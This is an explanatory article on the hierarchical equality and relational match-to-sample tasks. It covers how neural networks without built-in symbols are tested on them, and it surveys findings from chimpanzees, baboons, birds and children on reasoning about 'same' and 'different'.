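# Hierarchical Equality and Relational Match-to-Sample in Nonsymbolic Neural Networks

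## The task and what counts as solving it

The hierarchical equality task is a test of abstract reasoning. A learner sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects are identical in both pairs or different in both. The psychologist David Premack introduced the idea in 1983, in work with chimpanzees, and proposed that language makes success possible. Psychologists have since given versions of the task to many animals and to young children. More recently, AI researchers have used it as a small, exactly defined case in an old dispute over whether a neural network that starts with no symbols for "same" and "different" can learn to reason about relations, or whether its designer has to build such symbols in.

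### Two pairs and three equalities

The simpler underlying task is basic equality, which is deciding whether a = b for two objects a and b. In most of the network experiments, "equal" means exactly identical. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, give every object one fixed representation, so two occurrences of an object are always identical. Two photographs of the same apple from different sides would not count as equal under this definition.

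Hierarchical equality takes two pairs, (a, b) and (c, d), and the correct answer is the truth value of

(a = b) = (c = d).

The outer two equals signs each compare two objects and yield "true" or "false". The middle sign compares those two truth values, so a learner has three equalities to work out. There are four types of input. The objects in these examples come from *Varieties of sameness* (Kroger, Holyoak and Hummel, 2004).

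| Input type | First pair | Second pair | a = b | c = d | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same/same | apple, apple | hammer, hammer | true | true | positive |
| different/different | shoe, flower | bottle, bell | false | false | positive |
| same/different | apple, apple | shoe, flower | true | false | negative |
| different/same | shoe, flower | hammer, hammer | false | true | negative |

The different/different row tends to surprise newcomers. If one pair is a shoe and a flower and the other is a bottle and a bell, the answer is positive even though the four objects have nothing obvious in common, because both pairs are mismatched. The task follows the same pattern as an XNOR gate, a circuit element that outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs are the same. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, draw the whole task as three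 such gates, one for each pair and a third that takes the outputs of the other two.

Psychologists call this kind of reasoning second-order because it concerns a relation between relations. *The Importance of Inference in Relational Reasoning* (Kroupin and Carey, 2022) defines it as recognising that two pairs stand in the same relation while disregarding the individuals in each pair. Replacing both apples in the first row with teapots doesn't change the answer, and neither does replacing the hammers as well, so no fact about any particular object is evidence for either answer.

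No fact about one pair alone predicts the answer. In a set of 400 trials, 100 of each type, 200 have a "same" first pair. Of these, 100 are same/same (positive) and 100 are same/different (negative), so a guesser who knows only that the first pair is "same" is right half the time. The split is also even if the guesser knows only that the first pair is "different", or knows only the second pair. A learner who has mastered basic equality but applies it to a single pair therefore scores 50%, which is chance.

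This holds only if the experimenter balances the four types, which random sampling does not do. If each object is drawn independently from a set of 20, a pair will match one time in 20. Both pairs then differ on about 90% of trials, and a learner that always answers "positive" scores 90.5%. Geiger and colleagues therefore balanced both their training and test sets across the four types.

### The choice form

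Most experiments with animals and children use another form of the task, relational match-to-sample (RMTS). The learner sees a sample pair and two other pairs, and has to pick whichever of the two has the same relation as the sample. If the choices are hammer–hammer and shoe–flower, the right answer is hammer–hammer when the sample is apple–apple, and shoe–flower when the sample is bottle–bell.

RMTS grew out of a much easier test, ordinary match-to-sample, in which the learner sees an apple and then picks an apple over a hammer. Kroupin and Carey point out that the learner can pass the easier test with a very simple procedure, storing the sample and then looking for what it stored. This requires matching, but not an idea of sameness that the learner could apply to anything else. The procedure fails in RMTS because neither choice contains an apple.

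Premack's same–different task falls between the two tests in difficulty. It is equivalent to basic equality, since the learner gives one response to AA or BB and another to AB or CD. Gentner, Shao and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Learning same and different relations* that passing it may be necessary for RMTS but is not sufficient. The RMTS learner must also readily encode the sample and the correct choice in the same way, even when the materials change, and retain both encodings long enough to compare them.

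RMTS and the judgement form share their logic but differ in what the learner must do. In RMTS, one of the two choices always matches, so the learner only has to pick the better one and never has to state whether two relations are equal. In the judgement form, the learner sees two pairs and must state whether their relations are equal, which means giving the same verdict to same/same and to different/different.

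Kroger, Holyoak and Hummel call a pair such as apple–apple "O-same", for sameness of objects, and a display whose two pairs have matching relations "R-same", for sameness of relations. RMTS can be solved by coding each pair as O-same or O-different and looking for a match, whereas in the judgement form the answer itself is whether the display is R-same. To test the effect of the extra level, they showed adults a series of figures, each made of four coloured squares, and asked them to judge whether a given property had changed from one figure to the next. In one condition the property was the colours, and in another it was whether the top pair matched and whether the bottom pair matched. In the most abstract condition it was the relation between those two relations, so a figure with red–red above green–blue counted as R-different. Decision times rose with each level. Every trial involved four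 comparisons, so the delay is hard to attribute to extra steps, provided that each comparison takes about equally long.

RMTS is difficult partly because it presents six objects, where the judgement form presents four, and partly because learners often aren't told what kind of match to look for. A participant may be able to represent "same" and "different" and still match on colour or shape, because that seemed to be what the task required. Kroupin and Carey emphasise this possibility, which means that failure at RMTS does not by itself show that the ability is missing. They also note that words can simplify the task. Someone who labels each pair "same" or "different" has three labels to compare instead of six objects, and can match "same" to "same" as in the easy test.

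The choice form has a balancing problem too. Some studies of children used only "same" samples, which a child can pass by learning to always choose the pair whose items match each other, without consulting the sample. Shivaram, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Language in Forming the Concepts Same and Different*, cite that objection as a reason for testing "same" samples, "different" samples and a mixture. In another variant, one pair matches the sample by relation and the other matches it by object. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) gives this variant to AI models that take in images and reports how often a model chooses the relational match. It treats that rate as a bias because neither choice is strictly an error. Scores from two studies that both use the name "RMTS" are therefore not always comparable.

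### A network without symbols

The simplest network in the debate is the feed-forward network, in which numbers pass from input to output with no loops. Each object enters as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. In the version of the task that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses, an object is four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, two objects are equal only if all four numbers agree, and the input x is the four objects laid end to end, sixteen numbers in all. A hidden layer then computes many weighted sums of the input and sets every negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU. An output layer takes weighted sums of what remains and turns them into probabilities for "positive" and "negative" with a function called softmax:

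h = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁), y = softmax(hW₂ + b₂).

The weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ start with random values. The network trains on batches of labelled examples. After each batch, gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

The hidden layer is there for a reason. Suppose a network had none and scored a pair by a single weighted sum, s(a, b) = u·a + v·b + k, with a score above zero meaning "same". Then for any two objects

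s(a, a) + s(b, b) = s(a, b) + s(b, a),

since both sides add up the same terms. But the left side consists of two "same" pairs and has to be positive, while the right side consists of two "different" pairs and has to be negative. No choice of weights can do both. Even basic equality is out of reach for a weighted sum, and ReLU is what breaks the identity.

"Nonsymbolic" describes what the designer put into such a network. It has no operator for equality and no variables, which are slots that can hold any object while a rule applies to them. It has only weights, which it learns from examples. The training labels come from a symbolic rule, and Geiger and colleagues concede that on some definitions this might make the network symbolic too. They reply that crows, baboons and children in some of these experiments get feedback from the same kind of rule. A network that starts without symbols might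 still develop internal states that function as symbols during training.

### New objects only

Researchers usually test a network on a random part of the data that they held out of training. This test is too lenient for equality, because a network can pass it without ever comparing one object with another. The 20 objects in the earlier example form 400 ordered pairs, which combine into 160,000 possible inputs to the hierarchical task. If the experimenter holds out a random fifth of those inputs, every pair will still almost certainly appear in training many times. A network could store a separate answer for each pair (apple–apple "same", apple–hammer "different"), combine two of them on each trial, and get every held-out input right. It would have no stored answer for a pair of objects that were not in training, such as two kumquats.

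To guard against memorisation, the test set contains only objects that never occur in training, in any combination. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues adopted this standard from the earlier debate between Marcus and his critics, and it has become common. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) applies it to transformers, the architecture behind large language models, on the grounds that memorising the training data is easy, so only unseen symbols measure reasoning. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) train on a fixed set of symbols and draw new ones for every test input. For a noisy version of basic equality, they also calculate the score of an ideal memoriser, which treats every input as a noisy copy of some training symbol, as a baseline for their networks.

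The test is strict but limited. New objects are usually random vectors of the same length and from the same source as the old ones, so a network that passes may still fail on very different vectors. The result also depends on how the experimenter codes objects as numbers. If each object has its own separate input, the inputs for new objects remain untrained, and much of Marcus's argument depends on this point.

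### Two questions

The first question for the cases below is whether a nonsymbolic network can learn hierarchical equality well enough to pass a test on objects that were not in its training data, and how many training examples it needs. This question concerns behaviour, so a test score can answer it.

A test score cannot show how the network gets its answers. The obvious method is to work out the truth values of a = b and c = d, the intermediate equalities, and compare them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes two other methods that are also correct on every input. One works out only a = b as an intermediate step and leaves the second pair to the final step. The other carries forward only the identity of the first object and does all the comparing at the end. All three methods give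 the same answers on both familiar and new objects, so the second question, whether a trained network computes the two intermediate equalities, requires experiments on its internal states.

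## Chimpanzees, baboons, pigeons and crows

Chimpanzees readily learn ordinary match-to-sample, but Premack found that only some of them could pass RMTS. Those that succeeded had learned an artificial language in which pieces of plastic stood for words. In "The codes of man and beasts" (1983), Premack argued that an animal needs training in language, or something like it, to judge relations between relations.

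Premack's best-known subject was Sarah, a chimpanzee whose vocabulary of plastic tokens included ones for "same" and "different". Sarah passed RMTS. *Perception and Judgment of Abstract Same-Different Relations by Monkeys, Apes and Children* (Thompson, Rattermann and Oden, 2001) recounts that she also completed analogies about geometric forms and about the functions of objects. She later built her own analogies from a jumble of geometric pieces. Her ability clearly went beyond one kind of display. But Sarah had learned tokens, rules for combining them and a good deal of problem solving, so we cannot tell from her success which part of this training mattered.

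### Tokens for "same" and "different"

Oden, Thompson and Premack taught four infant chimpanzees with no such education to match objects, using only a lock and a cup. The infants at once matched new objects that looked nothing like either, but they never learned to match pairs, despite extensive training. They did perceive the relations, even though they could not use them to choose a matching pair. In a separate test, each infant handled a pair of objects fixed to a board and then a second pair made of new objects. The infants spent less time handling the second pair if it showed the same relation as the first, which suggests that the relation was already familiar to them.

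*Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations* (Thompson, Oden and Boysen, 1997) then separated the effect of token training from that of language training. Three of the chimpanzees had no language training, but had learned in an earlier task to pick a heart-shaped token for two like objects and a diagonal bar for two unlike ones. They had also been taught with number tokens. The fourth chimpanzee was Sarah, and the fifth had learned neither tokens nor language.

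| Chimpanzee | Earlier training | Correct on RMTS |
|---|---|---|
| First | tokens | 91% |
| Second | tokens | 81% |
| Third | tokens | 84% |
| Sarah | tokens and language | 81.2% |
| Fifth | neither | 53% |

Chance was 50%. No tokens were present during the test, and the experimenters rewarded the four successful animals whichever pair they chose, so the rewards could not teach them the answer. The four matched relations from the first set of objects onwards, and again on two further problems with new pairs. Christie and Gentner (2014) report that they needed as few as 32 trials.

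Thompson and colleagues credit the tokens because the three animals without language did as well as Sarah. They propose that seeing a pair brings its token to mind. Apple–apple and bottle–bottle both call up the heart, so the chimpanzee only has to match heart to heart. Words offer people the same shortcut. On this view, the chimpanzees could already perceive sameness, as the infants could, and the tokens gave them a concrete stand-in for it.

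The study's weak point is its comparison with untrained animals, which rests on one chimpanzee. That animal scored only 70% at matching single objects, even when only correct answers were rewarded, so its failure may be partly due to a general weakness at matching. The study also doesn't show what the tokens changed. Kroupin and Carey (2021), in *Population differences in performance on Relational Match to Sample (RMTS)*, point out that token training might create a new mental representation of "same", or might just make an existing one more noticeable.

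Tokens helped macaques much less. Washburn, Thompson and Oden trained macaques to choose a circle after a like pair and a triangle after an unlike one. The monkeys extended this to new pairs but still failed to match AA with BB. Other macaques failed the perceptual test too. After seeing one pair, adults spent 52% of their looking time on a pair with a new relation and 48% on a pair with the old one, which was no different from chance. They did spend 60% on a new object rather than a familiar one. Thompson, Rattermann and Oden concluded that a token can stand for a relation only if the animal already perceives that relation, and that for macaques the circle and triangle were only cues. Flemming, in *An Analogical Paradox for Nonhuman Primates*, describes the division between "analogical" apes and "paleological" monkeys as the dominant view of the time. If that view was right, monkeys should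 fail RMTS with or without tokens.

### Success without tokens

Two baboons had already passed a version of the task with much larger displays. Fagot, Wasserman and Young (2001), in *Discriminating the relation between relations*, showed them samples of 16 pictures, either all alike or all different, and offered choices that contained none of the sample's pictures. The baboons learned to match by relation and still did so when the samples were made of new pictures. Cook and Wasserman (2007), in *Learning and transfer of relational matching-to-sample by pigeons*, extended the result to pigeons, again with arrays of many items. Blaisdell and Cook (2005), in *Two-item same–different concept learning in pigeons*, used pairs for the easier task of basic equality and taught pigeons to classify two items as same or different.

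The next baboon study, Fagot and Parron's *Relational Matching in Baboons (Papio papio) With Reduced Grouping Requirements*, used pairs. Six baboons trained on figures made of two touching patches of colour, and their learning transferred to new colours. Fagot and Thompson (2011) then used the standard task, with separate shapes, in *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons (Papio papio) in Two-by-Two-Item Analogy Problems*. Twenty-nine baboons with no symbol training could enter test boxes from their outdoor enclosure whenever they liked. They worked at a touch screen and earned wheat for each correct choice.

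Six of the 29 baboons learned the task. Five of those also passed with new shapes, even when the wrong pair contained a shape from the sample. After two triangles, for instance, they had to choose two squares over a triangle and a circle. An animal that looks for a familiar shape would choose the wrong pair. The baboons worked at their own pace for about two months and completed hundreds of thousands of trials between them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think*. One successful baboon took 179 sets of 100 trials to reach 80% correct, and another took 154. A year later they relearned the task in 39 and 17 sets.

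This result rules out the strong form of Premack's hypothesis, that no animal can match relations without language or tokens. The evidence is still consistent with a weaker form, that tokens help, because 23 baboons failed and the successful ones needed far more practice than the chimpanzees' 32 trials. But that gap exaggerates the benefit of tokens, because the 32 trials don't include the chimpanzees' earlier training with the heart and bar tokens.

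Long training requires repeating displays, so an animal can memorise the right choice for each. Kroupin and Carey find signs of this in primate studies that ran for up to 60,000 trials, where most of the animals that did well on trained displays failed on new ones. The baboons' transfer to new shapes is therefore better evidence of relational matching than their training scores. Researchers test networks on objects absent from training for the same reason.

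There is less evidence from other primates. Truppa and colleagues (2011), in *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, found that one capuchin passed with pairs after extensive training, and Vonk (2003) reported that a gorilla and some orangutans matched relations after relatively little training. On a different test of relational similarity, Haun and Call, in *great apes capacities to recognize relational similarity* (2009), found some success in chimpanzees and bonobos but none in gorillas or orangutans, so the ranking of species evidently depends on the test.

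Crows and parrots succeeded most quickly without tokens. Smirnova and colleagues (2015) tested crows, and Obozova and colleagues used the same approach with parrots. None of the birds had been in an experiment before. They first practised ordinary matching extensively, choosing the card that matched the sample in identity, colour, size or number of items. The experimenters then introduced RMTS trials and rewarded either choice. The birds passed from the first session, matching relations of size, colour and shape.

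Before each true RMTS trial, the birds also had three easier trials of the form "does AA go with AA or with BC?", on which the experimenters rewarded only the correct choice. A bird could find the correct card by matching either the objects or the relation between them, so the rewards favoured both methods. In the first session the birds scored 78% on the true RMTS trials and 76% on the easier ones. Kroupin and Carey take this immediate success as a reason to think that the earlier matching lessons contributed a lot to it, though every bird received more than one kind of training.

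Their own experiments with human adults suggest how such lessons might help. The adults saw a sample of two identical items and could match it either by relation or by a partial resemblance between objects. Without training, they chose each about half the time. Eight trials of matching by size or number made relational choices more common, while eight trials of matching by identity or colour had no reliable effect. Adults already have the concepts "same" and "different", so the trials must have changed which kind of match they thought relevant. If the crows' lessons worked the same way, the crows also had those concepts before they met the task, but nobody has yet shown this. Based on their work with networks, Geiger and colleagues raise the related possibility that earlier training on simple equality explains how some animals manage the harder task.

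Some summaries of this literature are out of date about which species can pass RMTS. In 2014 Christie and Gentner still wrote that pigeons and even monkeys generally fail it. Geiger and colleagues first limit success at matching one "same" pair to another to great apes with language or special training, but later in the same introduction they credit pigeons, crows and baboons with real generalisation to new items. The older claim is nearly right, however, as a description of what animals do without training.

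### Matching by variability

The main sceptical explanation is that these animals compare how varied the displays look. Sixteen identical pictures make a uniform display and sixteen different ones make a cluttered display, so an animal could match uniform to uniform and cluttered to cluttered with no idea of sameness. Researchers measure this variety as entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the display's items that are of kind i. Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0 bits and sixteen different ones have 4 bits. When Fagot and colleagues varied the number of pictures and mixed repeated with unrepeated ones, their two baboons' choices suggested that entropy played a key role. It would also explain why, as Kroupin and Carey report, animals that persistently fail with pairs succeed with arrays of 16.

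With pairs, the difference in entropy between "same" and "different" shrinks from 4 bits to 1, so an animal that relies on a general impression of clutter should struggle, and most animals do. But success with pairs doesn't show whether an animal matches by entropy or by relation. A pair has an entropy of 0 if its items match and 1 if they don't, so both strategies lead to the same choice on every trial.

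Flemming, Thompson and Fagot (2013), in *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations*, therefore used displays of four shapes, which can be partly the same. They tested eight baboons that had already passed with pairs, and eight human adults. Both groups first learned to match AAAA with BBBB rather than CDEF, which took the baboons 400 trials on average and the humans about 35. The experimenters then added mixed samples such as AAAB, which had no correct answer, and recorded whether participants matched each one to an all-same or an all-different display.

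| Sample | Entropy (bits) | Choice expected from entropy | Choice both species favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAA | 0 | same | same |
| AAAB | 0.81 | mostly same | different |
| AABB | 1.0 | evenly split | different |
| AABC | 1.5 | mostly different | different |
| ABCD | 2.0 | different | different |

Baboons and humans both matched AAAB to "different" more often than chance, even though its entropy is closer to that of a uniform display. They also matched AABB, whose entropy is exactly halfway between those of uniform and all-different displays, to "different". The baboons' choices across the five kinds of sample correlated almost perfectly with the humans' (r = 0.998). Both species seem to have treated a display as "same" only if all its items matched.

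Entropy still had some influence. The baboons chose "different" more often as variety increased, and both species were at chance when the odd shape was at one end of the row, as in AAAB or BAAA. In a similar earlier experiment by Young and Wasserman, up to 20% of human participants relied mainly on entropy. The predictions also assume that an animal perceives equal steps in entropy as equal. But if the first departure from uniformity looks especially large, AAAB may seem closer to ABCD than to AAAA, and an animal matching by perceived variety would behave just as these baboons did. The results are strong evidence against the simplest version of the entropy account, but not against every version.

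Another experiment tested whether baboons relied on overall variability, using pairs in which colour and shape varied separately. Four of the trained baboons saw a pair such as two identical shapes in different colours. The choice pairs, which appeared afterwards, showed whether colour or shape counted on that trial. Training on this task took an average of 58,541 further trials. When colour and shape showed the same relation, the baboons were about 95% correct. When they conflicted, so that overall variability was no guide, accuracy fell to 55% on colour trials and 62% on shape trials. One baboon, Dan, stayed reliably above chance on both, at about 69% and 70%. Overall variability can't easily explain Dan's scores. The other three scored much lower, which suggests that they either relied on it or could not ignore the irrelevant dimension.

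### What a concept of sameness should do

In 2008, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli made the strongest case against analogy in animals. They accept that animals perceive relations but, in Kroupin and Carey's summary, deny that any nonhuman animal can turn a perceived relation into a symbol that is "independent of any particular source of stimulus control" and can be used systematically in further reasoning. They also doubt that RMTS is a good test of analogy.

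Much of the evidence fits their view. An animal can pass RMTS by reducing each display to a single perceived quality and then matching the qualities, which is ordinary matching with one extra step of perception. The macaques with the circle and triangle responded correctly to pairs they had never seen, but could not use what they had learned for anything else. The baboons' need for 15,000 or more trials would also be surprising if they had a general concept of sameness from the start, because such a concept should apply to new cases without new training.

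The last of these points is the easiest to answer, since the baboons may have already had the concept and needed the practice to learn what the task required. Kroupin and Carey accept that some animals lack the capacity altogether, but argue that a species must have it if its members pass by matching the relations. They therefore take the successful training studies to show that crows, parrots, baboons, rhesus macaques and chimpanzees do not lack the capacity.

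The demand for independence from particular stimuli is more serious, and researchers can test it. The four baboons from the colour-and-shape experiment later did trials in which the sample showed its relation in one dimension and the choices showed theirs in the other. For example, if the sample was two bars of the same colour, the correct choice was a pair of identical white shapes. The baboons averaged 63% correct on these trials, with individual scores from 54% to 76%, compared with an average of 77% on ordinary trials. Some animals therefore seem to carry a relation from colour to shape, but with a considerable loss of accuracy. In a reply to Penn and colleagues, Thompson and Flemming (2008) had defended RMTS as a test of analogy and argued that some animals do treat relations much like symbols.

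A parrot called Alex met a stricter standard in a different task, described in *Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication*. Alex looked at two objects, was asked what was the same or what was different, and answered "color", "shape" or "mah-mah", his word for material. The objects could be alike in one respect and different in another, so he could not answer from an overall impression of variety. The paper argues that symbols are probably critical for this kind of success. Because Alex had learned spoken labels, his case gives some support to a modest version of Premack's idea, in which symbols extend what an animal can do with a relation. Alex judged one pair at a time, so the task does not show that he could compare two relations.

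### Concepts by degrees

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli ask whether an animal has a symbol for sameness. Wasserman, Castro and Fagot (2017), in *Relational Thinking in Animals and Humans*, offer a graded account instead. As described by Geiger and colleagues, who took it as an inspiration for their networks, animals learn relations that hold for new items, but by degrees. On this account, how well the learning transfers depends on how varied the training items were. Animals need hundreds, thousands or tens of thousands of trials to succeed, and even then they make frequent mistakes.

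This explains much that an all-or-none view leaves puzzling. The same species can pass with 16 pictures and struggle with two, and a baboon can match relations across dimensions at 63%, which is above chance but short of mastery. The wide differences between individuals and species are also easier to explain, since they need not depend on whether a learner has one special faculty. Tong and Pehlevan's work on networks suggests one way to model such differences, through how much a learner's internal representations change during training.

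Graded scores, however, are weaker evidence for graded concepts than they seem. An animal with an all-or-none concept of "same" would also score 75% if it used the concept on half the trials and guessed on the rest. The humans in the four-shape experiment had words for both relations and also wavered over AAAB. To find out whether the concept itself is graded, an experimenter would have to examine what happens inside the learner between seeing the pairs and choosing one, which behavioural tests on crows or baboons do not show.

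Recent work has moved towards tasks that need less training. *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* objects that matching tasks take many trials and that variability alone can explain success on them. It favours tests in which an animal maps positions in one spatial layout onto another. *Relational similarity in wild bumblebees* (Martin-Ordas, 2025) continues this approach and examines how the complexity of the spatial alignment matters. These tests measure relational similarity in a broader sense, and passing one would not show that a bee can match "same" to "same" and "different" to "different".

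## Children with and without words for "same"

Studies of children offer another way to test Premack's idea that language makes relational matching possible. English-speaking children learn the words "same" and "different" at about three or four, when they are already old enough for matching tasks, so researchers can compare children who know the words with those who don't. Premack collected some data himself but never published it. Hochmann, Tuerk and colleagues (2017) recount his summary in *Children's representation of abstract relations in relational/array match-to-sample tasks*: children below about four fail RMTS, children of four and a half match "same" pairs but not "different" ones, and some may not match both until they are six.

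### Teaching a label

Christie and Gentner (2014), in *Language Helps Children Succeed on a Classic Analogy Task*, gave preschool children eight RMTS trials each, using cards that each showed two shapes. Every sample was a "same" pair. The experimenter asked which of the other two cards was more like the sample and was equally encouraging whichever one the child chose.

Some groups had help. One group first did four practice trials in which the experimenter pointed out the right card. Another group taught a puppet the words "same" and "different" by labelling pairs of objects, with corrections, until they got five in a row right or reached 24 cards. Nobody used the words in the matching task that followed. With another group, the experimenter called each sample card a "truffet", a made-up word, and asked which of the other two cards was also a truffet.

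| Condition | Two-year-olds | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 55% (16 children) | 56% (16) | 65%* (18) |
| Practice with feedback | 50% (13) | 56% (13) | not tested |
| "Same" and "different" taught first | 53% (13) | 69%* (13) | not tested |
| Sample called a "truffet" | 65%* (15) | 71%* (16) | 79%* (16) |

An asterisk marks a score reliably above chance.

The younger children failed even though they understood the game. Nearly all of them passed two easy trials in which, for example, a yellow flower in a vase went with a red flower in a vase. The practice group was included because children might see the relation but not realise that it counts as a match. Being shown the right card four times did not help them, but that is not much practice, and the experimenter never explained why the card was right.

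No group looked at the puppet's cards without hearing the words. The trained three-year-olds labelled 11 pairs on average, so they had more practice looking at pairs than the other groups, which alone might have helped. Their advantage over three-year-olds without word training was also marginal (p = .051). Better evidence comes from within the trained group, where children who learned to label quickly went on to score 83% and the slower ones 57%. Six of the 13 labelled the first five cards correctly, so they probably knew the words before the study.

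Psychologists interpret these results in two ways. Some think a child who has not learned "same" has no mental representation of sameness that can be compared from one pair to another, and that language helps to create it. Others think the child already represents sameness, and that words only direct attention to it. Christie and Gentner argue that a shared name prompts children to compare two cards, and that children discover the common relation by comparing them. The truffet result fits this account, but it fits the attention account at least as well. The made-up word had no meaning that could teach the children the relation. They also did no better on the last three trials than on the first three, so if they formed a new concept during the task, they did so almost at once.

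Kroupin and Carey (2022), in *You cannot find what you are not looking for*, add that "truffet" is a singular noun applied to a pair, which strongly suggests that it names something about the pair as a whole. When every sample is a "same" pair, a child who took the word to mean "two alike" could ignore the sample and choose the pair whose items are alike.

### Infants and toddlers

If infants can represent sameness, words can't be the only source of that ability. Ferry, Hespos and Gentner (2015), in *Prelinguistic Relational Concepts*, tested this at seven and nine months using habituation. The experimenter shows pairs with one relation, same or different, until the infant loses interest, then shows new pairs with the familiar relation and new pairs with the other one. Longer looking at the other relation is evidence that the infant can tell the two apart. The 26 infants in the first experiment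 saw a single example pair and showed no sign of learning the relation. The 64 infants in the second saw four example pairs and generalised the relation to new objects. Earlier experience with the objects disrupted this learning, presumably because it drew attention to the objects themselves.

In *Comparison within pairs promotes analogical abstraction in three-month-olds*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues used the same approach with infants too young to understand language, and the infants also learned the relation. Infants can also learn syllable patterns such as ABA, which later became central to Marcus's argument about networks.

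Infants may succeed where three-year-olds fail because looking requires much less than choosing. In a habituation study, the infant sees one relation many times over a few minutes and only has to show interest in a new one. In RMTS, the child has to work out the relation in three pairs on every trial, and the right answer may switch from "same" to "different" on the next. Shivaram and colleagues point out that the infants also saw neatly aligned pairs and had to remember the relation only briefly, and that there is no evidence they remembered it after the session. The infant chimpanzees also noticed relations but did not match by them.

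An infant's representation may also be in the wrong form. Kroupin and Carey describe a proposal that infants remember a particular pair, such as two matching cups, and recognise other "same" pairs by their fit with it. That would be enough to tell AA from BC, but to match AA with BB, the child would have to hold all the objects in mind along with the cups, with no single symbol to stand in for them. In a related study, Hochmann, Mody and Carey (2016) trained infants to pick either the object that matched a sample or the one that didn't. Infants in the second group learned to avoid the match rather than to look for something different, so they apparently used only "same". A middle position in the dispute is therefore that infants do represent sameness, but words give older children a more usable version of it.

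Toddlers can also act on the relation. In *Toddlers Infer Higher-Order Relational Principles in Causal Learning*, Walker and Gopnik used a toy that switches on when the right blocks are on top of it. Some children saw it respond to two identical blocks, others to two different ones. The children were then offered two new pairs and asked to make the toy go. Children as young as 18 months picked the pair with the right relation after only two demonstrations. But the rule stays the same throughout, so a child can learn "use two alike" without matching one pair to another.

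Three-year-olds fail the same task. Walker, Bridgers and Gopnik (2016), in *The early emergence and puzzling decline of relational reasoning*, attribute the decline to what older children have learned about causes and to how they search for an explanation. By three, a child has seen many cases in which a particular kind of object makes something happen, and so has reason to try that explanation first. On this account, children later recover because the explanations they consider change. The decline is difficult to explain if three-year-olds lack the concept, because they would have to have lost it since they were toddlers. However, *Tracing the developmental trajectory of children's relational learning* notes that earlier studies with other tasks found gains over these years.

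Hoyos, Shao and Gentner, in *The paradox of relational development*, propose instead that the decline occurs because children of this age are learning nouns, which makes them focus on individual objects. If so, language would hinder relational matching for a while before it helped. The decline should also be smaller in children whose language puts more weight on verbs, so Carstensen and Walker (2017), in *The paradox of relational development is not universal*, studied children learning Mandarin. In a larger comparison two years later, Carstensen and colleagues found that three-year-olds in China passed the causal task. When the evidence fitted both an object and a relation, the Chinese children tended to choose the relation and American children the object.

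This is good evidence that the decline is not a fixed stage of development and that the American three-year-olds' difficulty comes at least partly from preference. It is weaker evidence about the role of nouns, since the upbringing of children in the two countries differs in many ways besides grammar.

### Pairs, arrays and explanations

Hochmann and colleagues asked whether young children find RMTS easier with 16 pictures than with two, as baboons and pigeons do. They tested 24 children of each age in each experiment. The children completed eight training trials and then a test without corrections.

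| Test | Age three | Age four | Age five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | not tested | 54% | 71% |
| 16 pictures, all alike or all different | 66% | 86% | not tested |
| Pairs, after training on those arrays | 54% | 67% | 73% |
| 16 pictures, all alike or 13 alike and 3 different | 52% | 65% | not tested |

Three-year-olds were above chance only when the two kinds of array differed greatly in variety. An array with 13 identical pictures and three odd ones has an entropy of about 1 bit, the same as a pair of different objects, and three-year-olds could not match such arrays either. When the experimenters added samples with intermediate variety, the children who made mistakes chose "different" increasingly often as variety increased. The youngest children therefore seem to have relied on an impression of variety that is too coarse to distinguish a pair of identical objects from a pair of different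 ones.

The averages for older children combine two very different groups. Seven of the 24 five-year-olds got every pair trial right, and the others did not score reliably above chance. When the experimenters asked the children to explain their last two choices, almost all those with perfect scores mentioned the relation, usually with the words "same" or "different", and none of the others did. Hochmann and colleagues conclude that children improve as explicit representations of the two relations become more available to them.

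The words may not have produced the success, since the children explained their choices after making them, and a child who has matched by relation has a relation to describe. Knowing the words is not enough to succeed at the task. Hochmann and colleagues report that nearly all English-learning four-year-olds understand "same" and "different", yet only one of the 24 in the first pair experiment got every trial right. Something else must change between four and six, and the researchers suggest that children notice the relation more as they get better at taking in a whole display and at resisting matches between single objects.

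### Training without labels

Kroupin and Carey tried to change what children look for without teaching them about sameness, an idea they borrowed from the training that preceded RMTS in the crow study. Four groups of 24 four-year-olds did eight RMTS trials without feedback, half with "same" samples and half with "different" ones. Three of the groups first did eight trials of an easier matching game, in which the experimenter explained any mistake. The fourth group started with RMTS.

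| Game played first | Correct on RMTS | Children with at least 7 of 8 right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1 |
| Match by number of shapes | 64% | 7 |
| Match by size | 66% | 5 |
| Match identical shapes | 54% | 2 |

A child who guesses gets at least seven right about 3.5% of the time, so chance could explain one such child in 24, but not five or seven. The games took minutes, involved no labels for "same" or "different" and never required the child to match one relation to another, so it is hard to see how they could have created a new concept. Kroupin and Carey infer that the children who succeeded already had usable representations of both relations, and had been looking for something else. Four-year-olds tend to match on shape and colour, even when the resemblance is only partial, such as two pointy shapes on different cards. The number and size games discourage this habit, while the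 identity game rewards it.

This is the best evidence for the attention reading, but it has some weak points. Most children still failed after training, and they may have lacked the concept. The shapes on each number card were identical, so a few children may have learned to look for that, though this can't explain the effect of the size game, which used one shape per card. The contrast with the identity game is also less certain than it looks. Kroupin and Carey compare each group with chance and with the untrained group. If the number and identity games were equally effective, a gap as large as seven children to two would still occur by chance about one time in seven.

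Another of Kroupin's results supports the same conclusion more directly. He changed the cards so that the objects in a pair were the same or different only in size, and shape and colour favoured neither choice. Four-year-olds then passed without training.

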